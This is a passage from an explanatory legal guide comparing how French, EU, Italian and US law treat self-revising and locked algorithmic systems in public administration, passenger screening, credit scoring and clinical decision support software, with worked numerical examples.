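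Under the amended Article 111(2), the high-risk duties apply to a system that was on the market before the new start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment agency that starts using a CV-ranking system in November 2027 can therefore keep it indefinitely without meeting those duties, as long as the design stays much the same. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model came onto the market, so another agency could buy a copy in 2029 and also be exempt. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, however old their software is.

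Under these transitional rules, changes to a system matter legally even though the definition makes adaptiveness optional. If the agency's system refits itself every month on recent hiring decisions, somebody will have to decide whether the refits count as changes to its design.

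## Checking whether the software can change its own rules

Software can be AI under the EU's definition even if it doesn't change while in use. But French and EU judges have restricted software that can rewrite its own rules, and an Italian court has defined AI by that ability. Anyone classifying a system should therefore find out whether its rules can change without a person approving the change.

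Retraining alone doesn't make a system self-revising. Suppose a municipality refits the school-bus formula every summer. An official sees that the cut-off would move from 2.8 km to 2.6 km, decides to accept the change, and signs. The program then applies the new figure for a year. The municipality is running a series of locked models. The system would be self-revising only if the program applied each new cut-off without the official's approval.

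Some written rules appear to change but don't. If a municipality grants transport to the 200 pupils who live farthest from school, the qualifying distance will differ every year, but the rule stays as people wrote it.

### French decisions by algorithm alone

The GDPR lets national law authorise solely automated decisions if that law provides safeguards. In 2018 the French parliament did this for individual decisions by public authorities, and a group of senators challenged the law before it took effect. Paragraph 66 of the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) records their objections. They argued that an authority that left a decision to an algorithm would give up its power to assess the individual case. They also objected that "self-learning" algorithms could revise their own rules, so an authority using one would not know which rules it had applied,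 and nobody could have published them beforehand. They argued that the government would in effect be handing its power to make regulations to software.

The Council, France's constitutional court, upheld the law but read it narrowly. According to paragraph 69, the law lets an algorithm assess someone's situation only under rules and criteria that the controller (the organisation responsible for the processing, here the public authority) has defined in advance. The authority may not apply any rules other than the law in force, so it doesn't give away its regulatory power. Finland's processing rules for automated decisions also rest on the idea of defining rules in advance.

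Paragraph 70 sets out three conditions:

- The decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the authority must describe the algorithm's main features to the person on request. If it can't do so without revealing a protected secret, the algorithm may not decide alone.
- The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which then has to decide without relying only on the algorithm.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data.

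Under paragraph 71, the authority must also keep control of the algorithm and how it evolves, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. The Council concluded from this duty that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's "control and validation" may not be the sole basis of an administrative decision.

Suppose a program that refits itself every month refuses a family a bus pass in January, and the parents ask why in March. If the program has moved the cut-off twice since then, an official who looks at the current version will give them the wrong reason. The duty to explain only partly accounts for the limit. If the program saved every version of its rule, the official could look up January's cut-off and explain the refusal correctly, but nobody at the municipality would have chosen that cut-off, so the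 problem under paragraph 69 would remain.

The limit covers only administrative decisions that software takes alone. It doesn't apply to a bank, or to an official who consults a self-revising system but actually makes the decision. The Council referred to algorithms "capable" (*susceptibles*) of revising their rules, so an authority can't defend such a system by showing that its rules haven't changed yet. The Conseil constitutionnel (2023) listed the decision among its case law on algorithms five years later.

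A locked model that the authority retrains once a year, with an official's approval, should pass this test. Although a fitting procedure produced the rule, it is more natural to suppose that the authority, as controller, "defined" it by examining and adopting it. If only hand-written rules counted, no algorithm that revises its rules could ever qualify, and the Council would have had no reason to mention validation.

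The model could still fail for other reasons. If the regulations set the limit at 3 km, an official can't make a fitted cut-off of 2.8 km lawful by signing it, because the authority may apply only the law in force. The authority must also be able to explain each result in detail. It can do that with the bus formula, but perhaps not with a large neural network, even one that never changes.

### Air passengers and "pre-determined" criteria

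The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has restricted software that can revise its own rules, even if it doesn't decide alone. Under the PNR Directive of 2016, airlines send passenger name records, which include details such as the itinerary, seat and means of payment, to a passenger information unit in each member state. The Ligue des droits humains, a human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred questions to the CJEU.

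Paragraph 177 of the CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) describes how the screening works. A program first compares the records with databases or with "pre-determined criteria". The unit's staff must individually review any hit before passing it to the authorities that can act on it. Those authorities also may not rely on the program's result alone when making a decision that seriously affects a passenger. As an example of pre-determined criteria, the European Commission has described a passenger who flies a route that drug traffickers often use, buys the ticket at the last moment and pays in cash.

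In paragraph 194 the Court held that the word "pre-determined" excludes "artificial intelligence technology in self-learning systems ('machine learning'), capable of modifying" the assessment process, its criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added in paragraph 195 that because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program flagged someone. The individual review would then risk becoming redundant, and the passenger might lose the right to an effective remedy in court, for example against a discriminatory result.

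This is stricter than the French decision in one respect. A French authority can keep a self-revising system if an official really makes the decision. In passenger screening, the law already required a person to review every hit, but the Court still excluded self-revising software. A reviewer who can't find out why the program flagged a passenger can only investigate from scratch or accept the result.

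Lawyers disagree about how much the Court excluded. Some see a de facto ban on machine learning in this field. The Court used the term "machine learning", and its complaint about opacity applies equally to a network that nobody has changed for years. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, reads the judgment more narrowly. In his view, the Court prohibited systems that change their criteria without any human intervention or review, "and/or" systems too opaque for a passenger to challenge in court. He thought this might cover most of the AI software available in 2022. It would not cover software that gave satisfactory reasons, and some learning methods include human intervention along the way. He didn't welcome these limits, since security agencies could get around the prohibition by choosing the right kind of AI.

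The scope of paragraph 194 depends on whether "capable of modifying" describes all machine learning or only one kind. The narrow reading seems better, because a locked model modifies nothing while in use, although the comma before the phrase suggests the broad one. Even on the narrow reading, paragraph 195 may still exclude many locked models for their opacity. Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), which Thönnes wrote with Niovi Vavoula, calls the exact scope "debatable" and argues that the judgment also matters for the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who don't need a visa. Belgium's Constitutional Court did not settle the point when it applied the judgment in October 2023, because it used almost the same wording. It prohibited the Belgian unit from using machine learning that could change the assessment without human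 intervention and control.

A learned model that officials retrain and approve every year would fail paragraph 194 on the broad reading but pass on the narrow one. Paragraph 201 requires the units to review their criteria regularly and update them in the light of experience, partly to reduce false alarms, and supervised yearly retraining could be a way of doing that. The model would still have to be transparent enough for staff to check each hit, for the passenger to understand how the criteria and the program work, and for a court to examine both. This looks possible with a formula of six readable weights, but it is much harder to see how a unit could do it with a large neural network.

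The legal scholar Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), doubts that criteria set by people are much safer. The Court lets officials draw on their experience of how suspicious passengers behave, but people stereotype too, and the patterns they think they see can be stigmatising. She is also not convinced that human profiling would produce fewer false alarms or be more transparent. The Commission's example is a passenger who books late and pays in cash, but someone flying home for a funeral may do the same.

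Gerards also sees risks in self-revising systems. A learned model can use harmless-looking facts, such as the distance from someone's home to the airport, as a stand-in for ethnicity, and a model that keeps learning from biased new data can worsen existing discrimination. Yet a model that can't adapt soon goes out of date. She puts more trust in the Court's procedural safeguards, such as documentation and clear criteria for the reviewers, and wishes the Court had also required protection against discrimination during training.

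Her objection is a good answer to the claim that written criteria are neutral, but it does less to weaken the Court's argument about remedies. Once a court has the criteria, a passenger's lawyer can argue that "paid in cash" is unfair, which would be impossible if nobody could identify the criterion.

### The Italian pacemaker tender

Italian lawyers cite a 2021 judgment for its definition of AI, although the dispute was about how many points a pacemaker should get in a public tender. *Sulla definizione di algoritmo* (Filicetti, 2023) quotes the judgment at length. The buyer wanted high-end pacemakers and offered 15 points for a device with an "algorithm" for both preventing and treating atrial tachyarrhythmias (abnormally fast rhythms in the heart's upper chambers), and 7 points for a device that did only one of the two.

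Abbott's pacemaker got 7. Its treatment function worked only when a specialist connected the device to external equipment and ran the test in person. A competing device from Microport responded automatically to frequent premature beats to keep them from developing into fibrillation, and the evaluation committee accepted this as treatment.

Abbott went to the regional administrative court in Lombardy and won. The court defined an algorithm as a finite sequence of well-defined instructions, and Abbott's function clearly met that definition. The tender didn't require the pacemaker to start the treatment itself. The court thought a device that diagnosed the arrhythmia and began treating it automatically would need an AI algorithm.

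The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, reversed this in judgment no. 7891 of 25 November 2021. It accepted the definition of an algorithm but found it too broad for a tender meant to reward advanced devices. It held that when people speak of an algorithm in a technological system, they mean automation, which reduces human intervention, whereas AI involves machine learning. An AI system applies preset rules and parameters but also "constantly" develops new criteria for drawing inferences from data. The buyer therefore didn't have to mention AI to ask for an automatic pacemaker.

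The Council was right to separate automation from AI, because a pacemaker can act without a doctor present by following a written rule such as "if premature beats become frequent, pace faster". Its definition of AI is less helpful. Taken literally, the word "constantly" excludes every locked model, even one retrained every year, because such a model applies preset parameters between retrainings. Paolucci (2022), in *Algoritmi e intelligenza artificiale alla ricerca di una definizione*, takes the passage to include supervised learning, in which people guide the training. On that reading, a locked model could count as AI. She also criticises the Council for leaving the boundary between a "modern" automated algorithm and AI unclear.

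No requirement for a human decision depends on the answer. The Council was interpreting one scoring criterion, and it only had to decide whether "algorithm" implied automation. Its definition is also not a safe guide to the AI Act, which covers locked models. Benelli (2025) reproduces the passage from the pacemaker case in *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza*, a digest of case law on AI. According to the law journal Giustizia Insieme, the main issue in a later tender case brought by the company Romeo Gestioni was instead how and on what conditions the use of AI in public contracts is lawful.

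### Approving a change

None of the three courts explained what an official has to do before signing off a retrained model. The official can check the bus formula by looking at one number, but the new weights of a model that uses forty facts about each applicant may mean little to them. A sensible method is to run last year's applications through both versions and read the cases in which the result differs. If 60 out of 5,000 change, an official can study them all in a few days and may notice that most of the new refusals come from one village. This would give the official real control of the change, though it might not supply the detailed explanation that a French authority owes each applicant.

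An authority might prefer to approve changes in advance, for example by letting the program refit itself monthly as long as the cut-off stays between 2.6 and 3.0 km. Medical device regulators accept something similar in change-control plans. Approving changes this way looks risky under the French decision, because the authority would have set the range beforehand but not the criterion that decides whether a child at 2.7 km gets a bus pass.

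A supplier can also change the software. Suppose an authority rents a language model and the supplier replaces it with a newer version without warning. The ban in paragraph 71 may not apply, because people at the supplier made the change and the model didn't revise itself. But the same paragraph requires the authority to keep control of how the algorithm evolves, and it can't do that if it learns of the new version only after applicants complain. It would need a contract that fixes the version or gives it time to test a new one before using it on applicants' cases.

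## Credit: deciding on a loan application

US regulators decided how to treat learned models in lending as early as the mid-1970s, when credit scoring was still new. They set the rules in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. According to BankersOnline, a website for bank compliance staff, the drafters wanted lenders to treat applicants fairly but still be able to make sound credit decisions. They divided all methods of evaluating applicants into two groups, scoring systems derived from data and everything else, and gave lenders more freedom with the first group.

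### Validated and judgmental systems

Regulation B's name for the first group is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring systems. The Federal Reserve (2010) calls them validated systems for short and lists four tests that a system must pass:

1. It rests on data that compare creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonable period.
2. Its purpose is to calculate applicants' credit risk for a legitimate business reason, such as reducing bad debts.
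3. Its developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically to the same standard.

Any other system is "judgmental". BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B* explains that a lender may lawfully automate its decisions with software that fails the tests, but that the software then counts as judgmental. So if a committee draws up a table of points and a program applies it to every applicant, the system is judgmental, even though nobody judges the applicants individually.

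Under the fourth test, a lender can't fit a model once and leave it alone for fifteen years. The French constitutional court was concerned about rules that change without anyone's approval, whereas Regulation B is meant to prevent rules from becoming outdated. A bank that retrains its model every year and has someone approve the result would address both concerns. The classification can also differ between lenders. If a small bank buys a scoring system developed by another company and it turns out not to predict defaults among the bank's own borrowers, the system no longer counts as validated for that bank.

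The distinction matters only for how the lender may take the applicant's age into account. In a validated system, age can be a predictive factor like any other, except that elderly applicants, whom the regulation's text on Lexaris defines as those aged 62 or older, must do at least as well on age as the most favoured younger group. In a judgmental system, the lender may consider age only to assess a relevant element of creditworthiness, such as whether an applicant about to retire will have enough income to repay a ten-year loan. Any lender may use age in an elderly applicant's favour.

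The difference probably exists because a committee that deducts points from young applicants may be acting on prejudice, while a lender with a validated system has evidence that age predicts default. But a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so that evidence is weakest for the groups it used to turn away.

Regulation B doesn't require a human decision for either rule-based software or learned models. It defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically" and determines, "alone" or together with other information, whether they are creditworthy.

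### The same scorecard from a statistician and a committee

Suppose a bank fits a logistic regression, the kind of formula used in the school-bus example, to its old loans. The formula uses two facts about each applicant:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -3 + 1.2m + 0.8j$$

Here *p* is the estimated chance of default, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of default. The variable *m* is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, and *j* is 1 if they have been in their job for less than a year; otherwise each is 0. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 25%.

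A risk of 25% corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.25 ÷ 0.75), or about −1.10, so the bank refuses an applicant if the two facts together add more than 1.90 to the starting value of −3. Dividing the added values and the 1.90 limit by 0.4 gives a scorecard in which a missed payment is worth 3 points, a new job is worth 2, and the limit is 4.75. The total can only be 0, 2, 3 or 5, so the bank can refuse applicants who score 5.

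| Applicant | Log-odds | Estimated risk | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | −3.0 | 4.7% | 0 | Loan |
| New job only | −2.2 | 10.0% | 2 | Loan |
| Missed payment only | −1.8 | 14.2% | 3 | Loan |
| Both | −1.0 | 26.9% | 5 | Refusal |

A committee could have written the same scorecard in an afternoon without any data. It could also have skipped the points and written "refuse anyone who has missed a payment and has been in their job for less than a year". The committee's rule would give every applicant the same answer as the statistician's formula.

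Regulation B treats the two scorecards differently only if they use age. Suppose the old loans show that being under 25 adds 0.8 to the log-odds, or 2 points. The bank now refuses a loan to a 23-year-old with a missed payment and a steady job, who has 5 points, but lends to a 40-year-old with the same record, who has 3. The bank may do this if the scorecard passes the four tests. It would be breaking the law if the committee had chosen those 2 points because its members thought young people were unreliable.

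### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

An American lender that refuses an applicant must state the specific main reasons, or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. For the applicant with 5 points in the original example, the reasons would be the missed payment and the short time in the job. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretations (CFPB, 2014) confirm that the Act and Regulation B apply to both judgmental evaluation and credit scoring. A lender that uses a large neural network therefore has the same duty, and must find out which facts actually led to the refusal.

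The bureau took over the regulation from the Federal Reserve in 2011 and reissued it as *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). In November 2025 it proposed changes, mainly to what counts as discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance called them "radical" in its *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) and argued that they would unfairly exclude many people from credit. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act, so the bureau can't abolish it by amending the regulation. But the regulation sets details such as what a notice must contain, and a lender should check those in the version that applied on the date of the refusal.

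### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

European law gives loan applicants more than a right to reasons. The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the credit score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that only the lenders made decisions. The state of Hesse's data protection authority declined to act, so OQ went to court.

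In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument that only the lender makes the decision. The Court relied partly on the finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Law360, *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). It also reasoned that SCHUFA's reading would leave applicants without protection, because the bank would have to explain the decision without usually knowing how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA, which does know, would not have to explain it. The Court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

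*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, notes that the Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle. A credit agency whose scores decide loans therefore needs one of the article's exceptions. According to the law firm Michalsons, the Court sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to determine whether a German exemption covered SCHUFA.

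A bank can't solve this problem by having an employee sign off on whatever result the score indicates, because the agency already made the decision when it produced the score. The Court didn't set a percentage at which a lender draws "strongly" on a score. If a bank treats the score as one of several factors and regularly lends to people with poor scores, the score probably isn't the decision.

The judgment refers to a "probability value", which fits the statistician's 26.9% better than the committee's 5 points. A credit agency that sold hand-made point totals might use that wording to argue that the judgment doesn't cover them. The argument would probably fail, because the Court's reasoning depends on how the score affects the applicant, and a total of 5 points has the same effect.

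### What an explanation has to contain

The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a later judgment about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. The customer wanted to know the logic behind the assessment.

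The Court held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. It doesn't have to hand over its algorithm, and a complicated formula alone would not be enough. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

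The Court suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result. The bank in the example could write, "If you had been in your job for at least a year, we would have estimated your risk at 14.2% and approved the loan." Most applicants would find this more useful than the equation. It is also easy to produce when the decision depends on only two facts. With four hundred facts, thousands of changes might have reversed the refusal, and someone at the company has to choose which one to mention and could pick one that is true but unhelpful.

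### The right to human intervention in consumer credit

Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, as reproduced by Lawplayer, gives consumers a right to human intervention by the lender whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", whether or not the decision was solely automated. The directive has applied since 20 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures*.

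The directive's word "involves" covers far more decisions than Article 22's "solely". Suppose a loan officer studies each application, treats the scorecard as one consideration among several, and often departs from it. Article 22 probably doesn't apply to the officer's decisions, but the directive does. It applies to both the committee's scorecard and the fitted one, because a program processes the applicant's data either way.

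The right lets consumers ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. They can also express their point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. The right does not entitle them to the loan. The directive does not cover mortgages. Because it is a directive, applicants have to rely on the national law that implements it.

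An applicant with 5 points might tell the bank that the missed payment was the bank's own error, or that she changed jobs because a competitor offered her twice the salary. The scorecard has no place for either fact. A reviewer who can consider them may reach a different result, but one who only adds 3 and 2 again will not. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, calls these safeguards' effectiveness debatable and thinks they may do little for consumers. That concern seems fair, because an explanation and a second look help little if the bank tells its reviewers to follow the score.

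### The dispute over logistic regression

The origin of the points matters much more under the AI Act, because only an AI system can be high-risk. The committee's scorecard is not an AI system, since people alone defined its rules. Whether the statistician's scorecard is an AI system is disputed. The dispute matters a great deal because credit scores come mainly from traditional techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees, according to the European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024).

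On 5 February 2025, Bertuzzi reported that a dispute between European Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines on the EU's definition of an AI system (*Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, 2025). The Commission published the guidelines a day later. Bertuzzi reported that they excluded systems based on logistic regression, as the banks had asked (*AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, 2025).

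In paragraph 42 of its guidelines, the European Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Optimisation here means searching for the best values, as the fitting procedure did when it found −3, 1.2 and 0.8. The paragraph could exclude logistic regression itself, or only software that makes such a search faster.

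The next sentence of the paragraph supports the banks. The Commission explains there that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing", and suggests that long-established use is a sign of this. Lenders have used logistic regression for decades. If the Commission had wanted to exclude only software that speeds up calculations, it is hard to see why it would have mentioned regression, especially the day after a dispute about it.

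The surrounding paragraphs suggest the opposite. The Commission's examples are learned models that speed up weather simulations and help satellites allocate bandwidth, and none is used to judge a person. A bank uses its scorecard to decide who gets a loan, not to speed up a calculation. Basic data processing, as the Commission defines it, also involves no learning, and a bank that fits weights to old loans has used learning to build its system. The ICCL concludes that logistic regression is within the definition.

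The banks are probably right about what the Commission intended, but the ICCL has the better reading of the Act. A court could therefore disregard the guidelines on this point. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (Data Protection Report, 2025) warned of this, while describing the possible exclusion as welcome news for the financial industry. In June 2026, the German actuaries' association still found considerable room for interpretation on regression (DAV, 2026).

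### Arguments for and against an exclusion

The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) makes the fullest case for leaving regression out of the Act. It argues that people choose the data and the form of the model, that anyone can see how much each fact contributes to the result, and that the same applicant always gets the same result. It adds that banks already validate these models independently, monitor them and document every change, so the Act would mostly duplicate existing work. The committee wrote the paper because it had seen signs that the Commission's AI Office might be reconsidering the exclusion.

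The European Central Bank takes a similar view. Its *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026) asked for generalised linear models, the family that includes linear and logistic regression, to be expressly excluded from the high-risk category when used on their own for credit scoring. It argued that the high-risk duties mainly address the problems of complex or self-learning "black boxes". The EU's insurance authority made a comparable request for insurers' models in April, according to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026). These requests are evidence that paragraph 42 hasn't settled the matter.

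Some of the industry's arguments confuse whether a model is learned from data with other properties of software. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, calls logistic regression a "traditional rule-based" model because it is deterministic, interpretable and doesn't change after deployment. But the 1.2 for a missed payment was learned from data, not written by a person, and a locked neural network is also deterministic and unchanging. The German committee lists logistic regression among methods without any form of machine learning, although the Commission's guidelines describe fitting a model to examples with known outcomes as supervised learning. The committee also wants to exclude classical expert systems, which the Commission names as AI.

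Interpretability is the industry's best argument. If a regression gives points for living in a certain postcode, an auditor can see the weight and ask whether the postcode is standing in for ethnicity. In a neural network, the auditor might never find the postcode's effect. But a visible weight can still be unfair, and somebody still has to check it. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission gives discrimination as a particular reason for including credit scoring, and simple formulas can discriminate just as complicated ones can.

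Existing supervision doesn't fully solve this either. The ECB acknowledges in the same opinion that bank supervisors generally will not or cannot pursue breaches of the AI Act, because they have a different mandate. Their main concern is whether the bank is sound, and a scorecard that predicts losses very well could still treat some applicants unfairly.

Both the ECB and the German committee accept that a regression can belong to a larger AI system. Suppose a neural network processes an applicant's bank statements and produces a number for "spending stability", which the bank feeds into its regression as a third input. The regression is still a simple weighted sum, but nobody can easily say what that number measures. A bank that wants to rely on paragraph 42 therefore has to check where its inputs come from as well as the final formula.

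### Credit scoring in the draft guidelines on high-risk systems

The European Commission's May 2026 draft discusses credit, point 5(b) of Annex III, in detail. One example is an AI system that calculates a score from payment behaviour and income to support a decision on a consumer loan or mortgage. Such a system is high-risk even if a loan officer makes the decision. A credit agency's system that supplies scores to other companies is also high-risk. A provider can't use the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, because scoring a person's creditworthiness is profiling.

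The entry excludes several related uses, including detecting financial fraud, assessing companies, and setting a price without also assessing creditworthiness. The Commission also excludes systems for credit that it considers non-essential, such as premium credit cards and travel loans. A bank could therefore use a model to refuse holiday loans without the high-risk duties, but those duties would apply if it intended the same model for ordinary loans too.

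The section on credit never mentions logistic regression. For deciding where one AI system ends and another begins, it refers readers to the guidelines on the definition, and so back to paragraph 42. The two scorecards from the example currently stand as follows:

| Law | Points fitted to old loans | Same points set by a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | May include age if the system passes the four tests | May not include points for age, except in favour of the elderly |
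| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies if no person takes a real part | Same |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Human intervention on request | Same |
| AI Act | Disputed; high-risk if it is AI | Not AI |

Oddly, a bank that checked its points against thousands of loans may therefore have to arrange human oversight under the AI Act, while a bank whose committee guessed them does not. A bank could try to avoid the requirement by fitting a regression, having a committee adopt the rounded points and asking a programmer to type them in. This probably wouldn't work, because Recital 12 excludes only rules defined "solely" by people, and these came from the data.

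The high-risk duties for credit start in December 2027. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that Isaca, an association of IT auditors, is urging lenders to test their scoring for bias now, since retraining takes months. The Commission's draft refers to banking rules to determine whether an older scoring system has changed enough to lose its exemption. These rules cover material changes to the models used to calculate how much capital a bank must hold. A bank that refits its scorecard every year should therefore record each change and keep the file that shows where the original points came from.

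## Medical devices: when a clinician must be able to decide

If medical software counts as a medical device in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will usually want evidence that it is safe and effective before it goes on sale. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2016, exempts some software that advises clinicians, but only if the clinician can check the advice and make the decision. A company can still sell software that acts without a clinician, but it has to convince the FDA first.

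### The four criteria

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains the exemption. Software has to meet all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
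3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it when they decide about a patient.

The first two criteria concern the software's input. A glucose result from the laboratory counts as medical information, but readings from a sensor that measures glucose all day count as a pattern, and a program that analyses them is a device. The FDA has never said how many readings make a pattern. In the FDA's 2022 webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software*, agency official Brendan O'Leary suggested thinking about what clinicians tell each other in a hallway. A doctor might mention that a patient's blood pressure is rising, but wouldn't recite hundreds of measurements.

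The third criterion excludes software that advises patients or their carers. It also excludes software that replaces or directs the clinician's judgement. The FDA interprets this to include software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment.

For the fourth criterion, the agency recommends that the maker state in plain language which facts the software uses, how the developers built and tested the algorithm, whose data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also alert the clinician to missing or unexpected information about the patient. This information takes time to read, so software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, fails the criterion.

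### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

None of the criteria depends on whether people wrote the rules. The FDA's guidance lists "AI/ML techniques" with expert panels and statistical modelling as approaches that a label might describe. A program that matches a patient's record to a treatment guideline is a typical example of exempt software, although in Europe it might count as an expert system and therefore as AI.

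Two of the FDA's examples show how the fourth criterion works. In one, a model trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites uses a woman's medical record, including her latest mammogram findings, to list follow-up options for her doctor. The model is a device because the maker doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, explain whether the test cases were independent of the training cases, or show which variables influenced the recommendation. In the other, a program ranks treatments for depression by analysing a database of clinical studies. It is also a device, because it neither gives the doctor the full studies nor identifies the ones that best match the patient. A very similar program that ranks cancer drugs is exempt because it does both.

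The maker of the mammogram model could presumably fix its problem by disclosing more. O'Leary said in 2022 that even deep neural networks can qualify. At the FDA's 2026 town hall for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, another official, Aneesh Deoras, said that large language models can too, if the clinician can review the basis of the recommendation.

It is less clear what that review would involve. A language model can cite a guideline for its advice, and a doctor can look it up to check whether the advice is sound, but the model may have arrived at the advice in some other way. For most patients, whether the advice is sound probably matters more than how the model reached it. Still, counting the cited guideline as the "basis" for the advice would be a generous reading of the word, and the FDA hasn't said whether a citation is enough.

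The exemption also depends only on what the software is meant to enable. Software in the US does not lose the exemption just because a doctor accepts all its recommendations without reading them. Under British data protection law, by contrast, it matters whether a person really took part in a decision. The FDA may ask a maker for tests of whether clinicians can use the information, but Deoras said the agency had no specific recommendations for those tests.

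### A dosing formula and a mole classifier

Oncologists calculate doses of carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug, with a formula that Hilary Calvert and colleagues published in 1989:

$$\text{dose (mg)} = \text{AUC} \times (\text{GFR} + 25)$$

GFR is the rate at which the patient's kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute, and AUC is the total exposure to the drug the doctor is aiming for. With a target of 5 and a filtration rate of 90, the dose is 5 × (90 + 25) = 575 mg. The researchers derived the formula from measurements of how fast patients cleared the drug, even though it looks like a written rule. The 25 therefore comes from data, like the fitted cut-off for the school bus.

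Suppose a program does this calculation for an oncologist. The filtration rate is a single test result, so the program meets the first two criteria. It meets the fourth because the oncologist can redo the calculation on paper. It strictly fails the third because it gives one specific dose, but the FDA would probably not act on that failure. In the 2022 webinar, Jessica Paulsen, another official, said that the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software for simple calculations that clinicians routinely use. That policy comes from separate guidance.

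A phone app that tells a diabetic how much insulin to inject before a meal can use equally simple arithmetic. If the patient needs one unit for every 10 g of carbohydrate and eats 60 g, the app recommends 6 units, plus perhaps 2 more if their blood sugar is already high. The FDA counts such an app as a device because its user is a patient and the decision is urgent.

An image classifier that decides whether a mole is malignant fails the first criterion, however well it explains its decision. The software in the FDA's example calculates the mole's fractal dimension, a measure of how irregular it is. Even if a programmer wrote a cut-off for that number by hand, the software would still be a device. The fourth criterion therefore matters only for software whose input and users meet the other criteria.

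| Software | Criteria it fails | Position under the FDA's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Carboplatin formula for an oncologist | 3 | Device rules probably not enforced |
| Insulin calculator for a patient | 3 and 4 | Device |
| Trained model with an undisclosed basis | 4 | Device |
| Ranking of cancer drugs that shows its studies | None | Exempt |
| Mole classifier | 1, 2 and 3 | Device |

### The 2022 guidance and its 2026 revision

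Critics of the 2022 guidance argued that it imposed conditions that the statute doesn't contain. One of them now chairs the Senate's health committee, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January with a minor correction. The four criteria come from the statute and did not change.

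The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. In 2022 the FDA held that such software failed the third criterion, and that a risk score for a specific disease counted as a single answer. Paulsen explained this position by pointing to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. A clinician who sees only one answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information.

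Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compare the two versions in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Software that gives a single answer still fails the third criterion, but the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger don't see why the agency didn't reinterpret the criterion instead, and they note that it can later withdraw the leniency.

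A program may now estimate a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test without FDA review. It needs review if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, because the doctor may not have time to check the estimate. It also needs review if it adds genetic variants with no established relevance.

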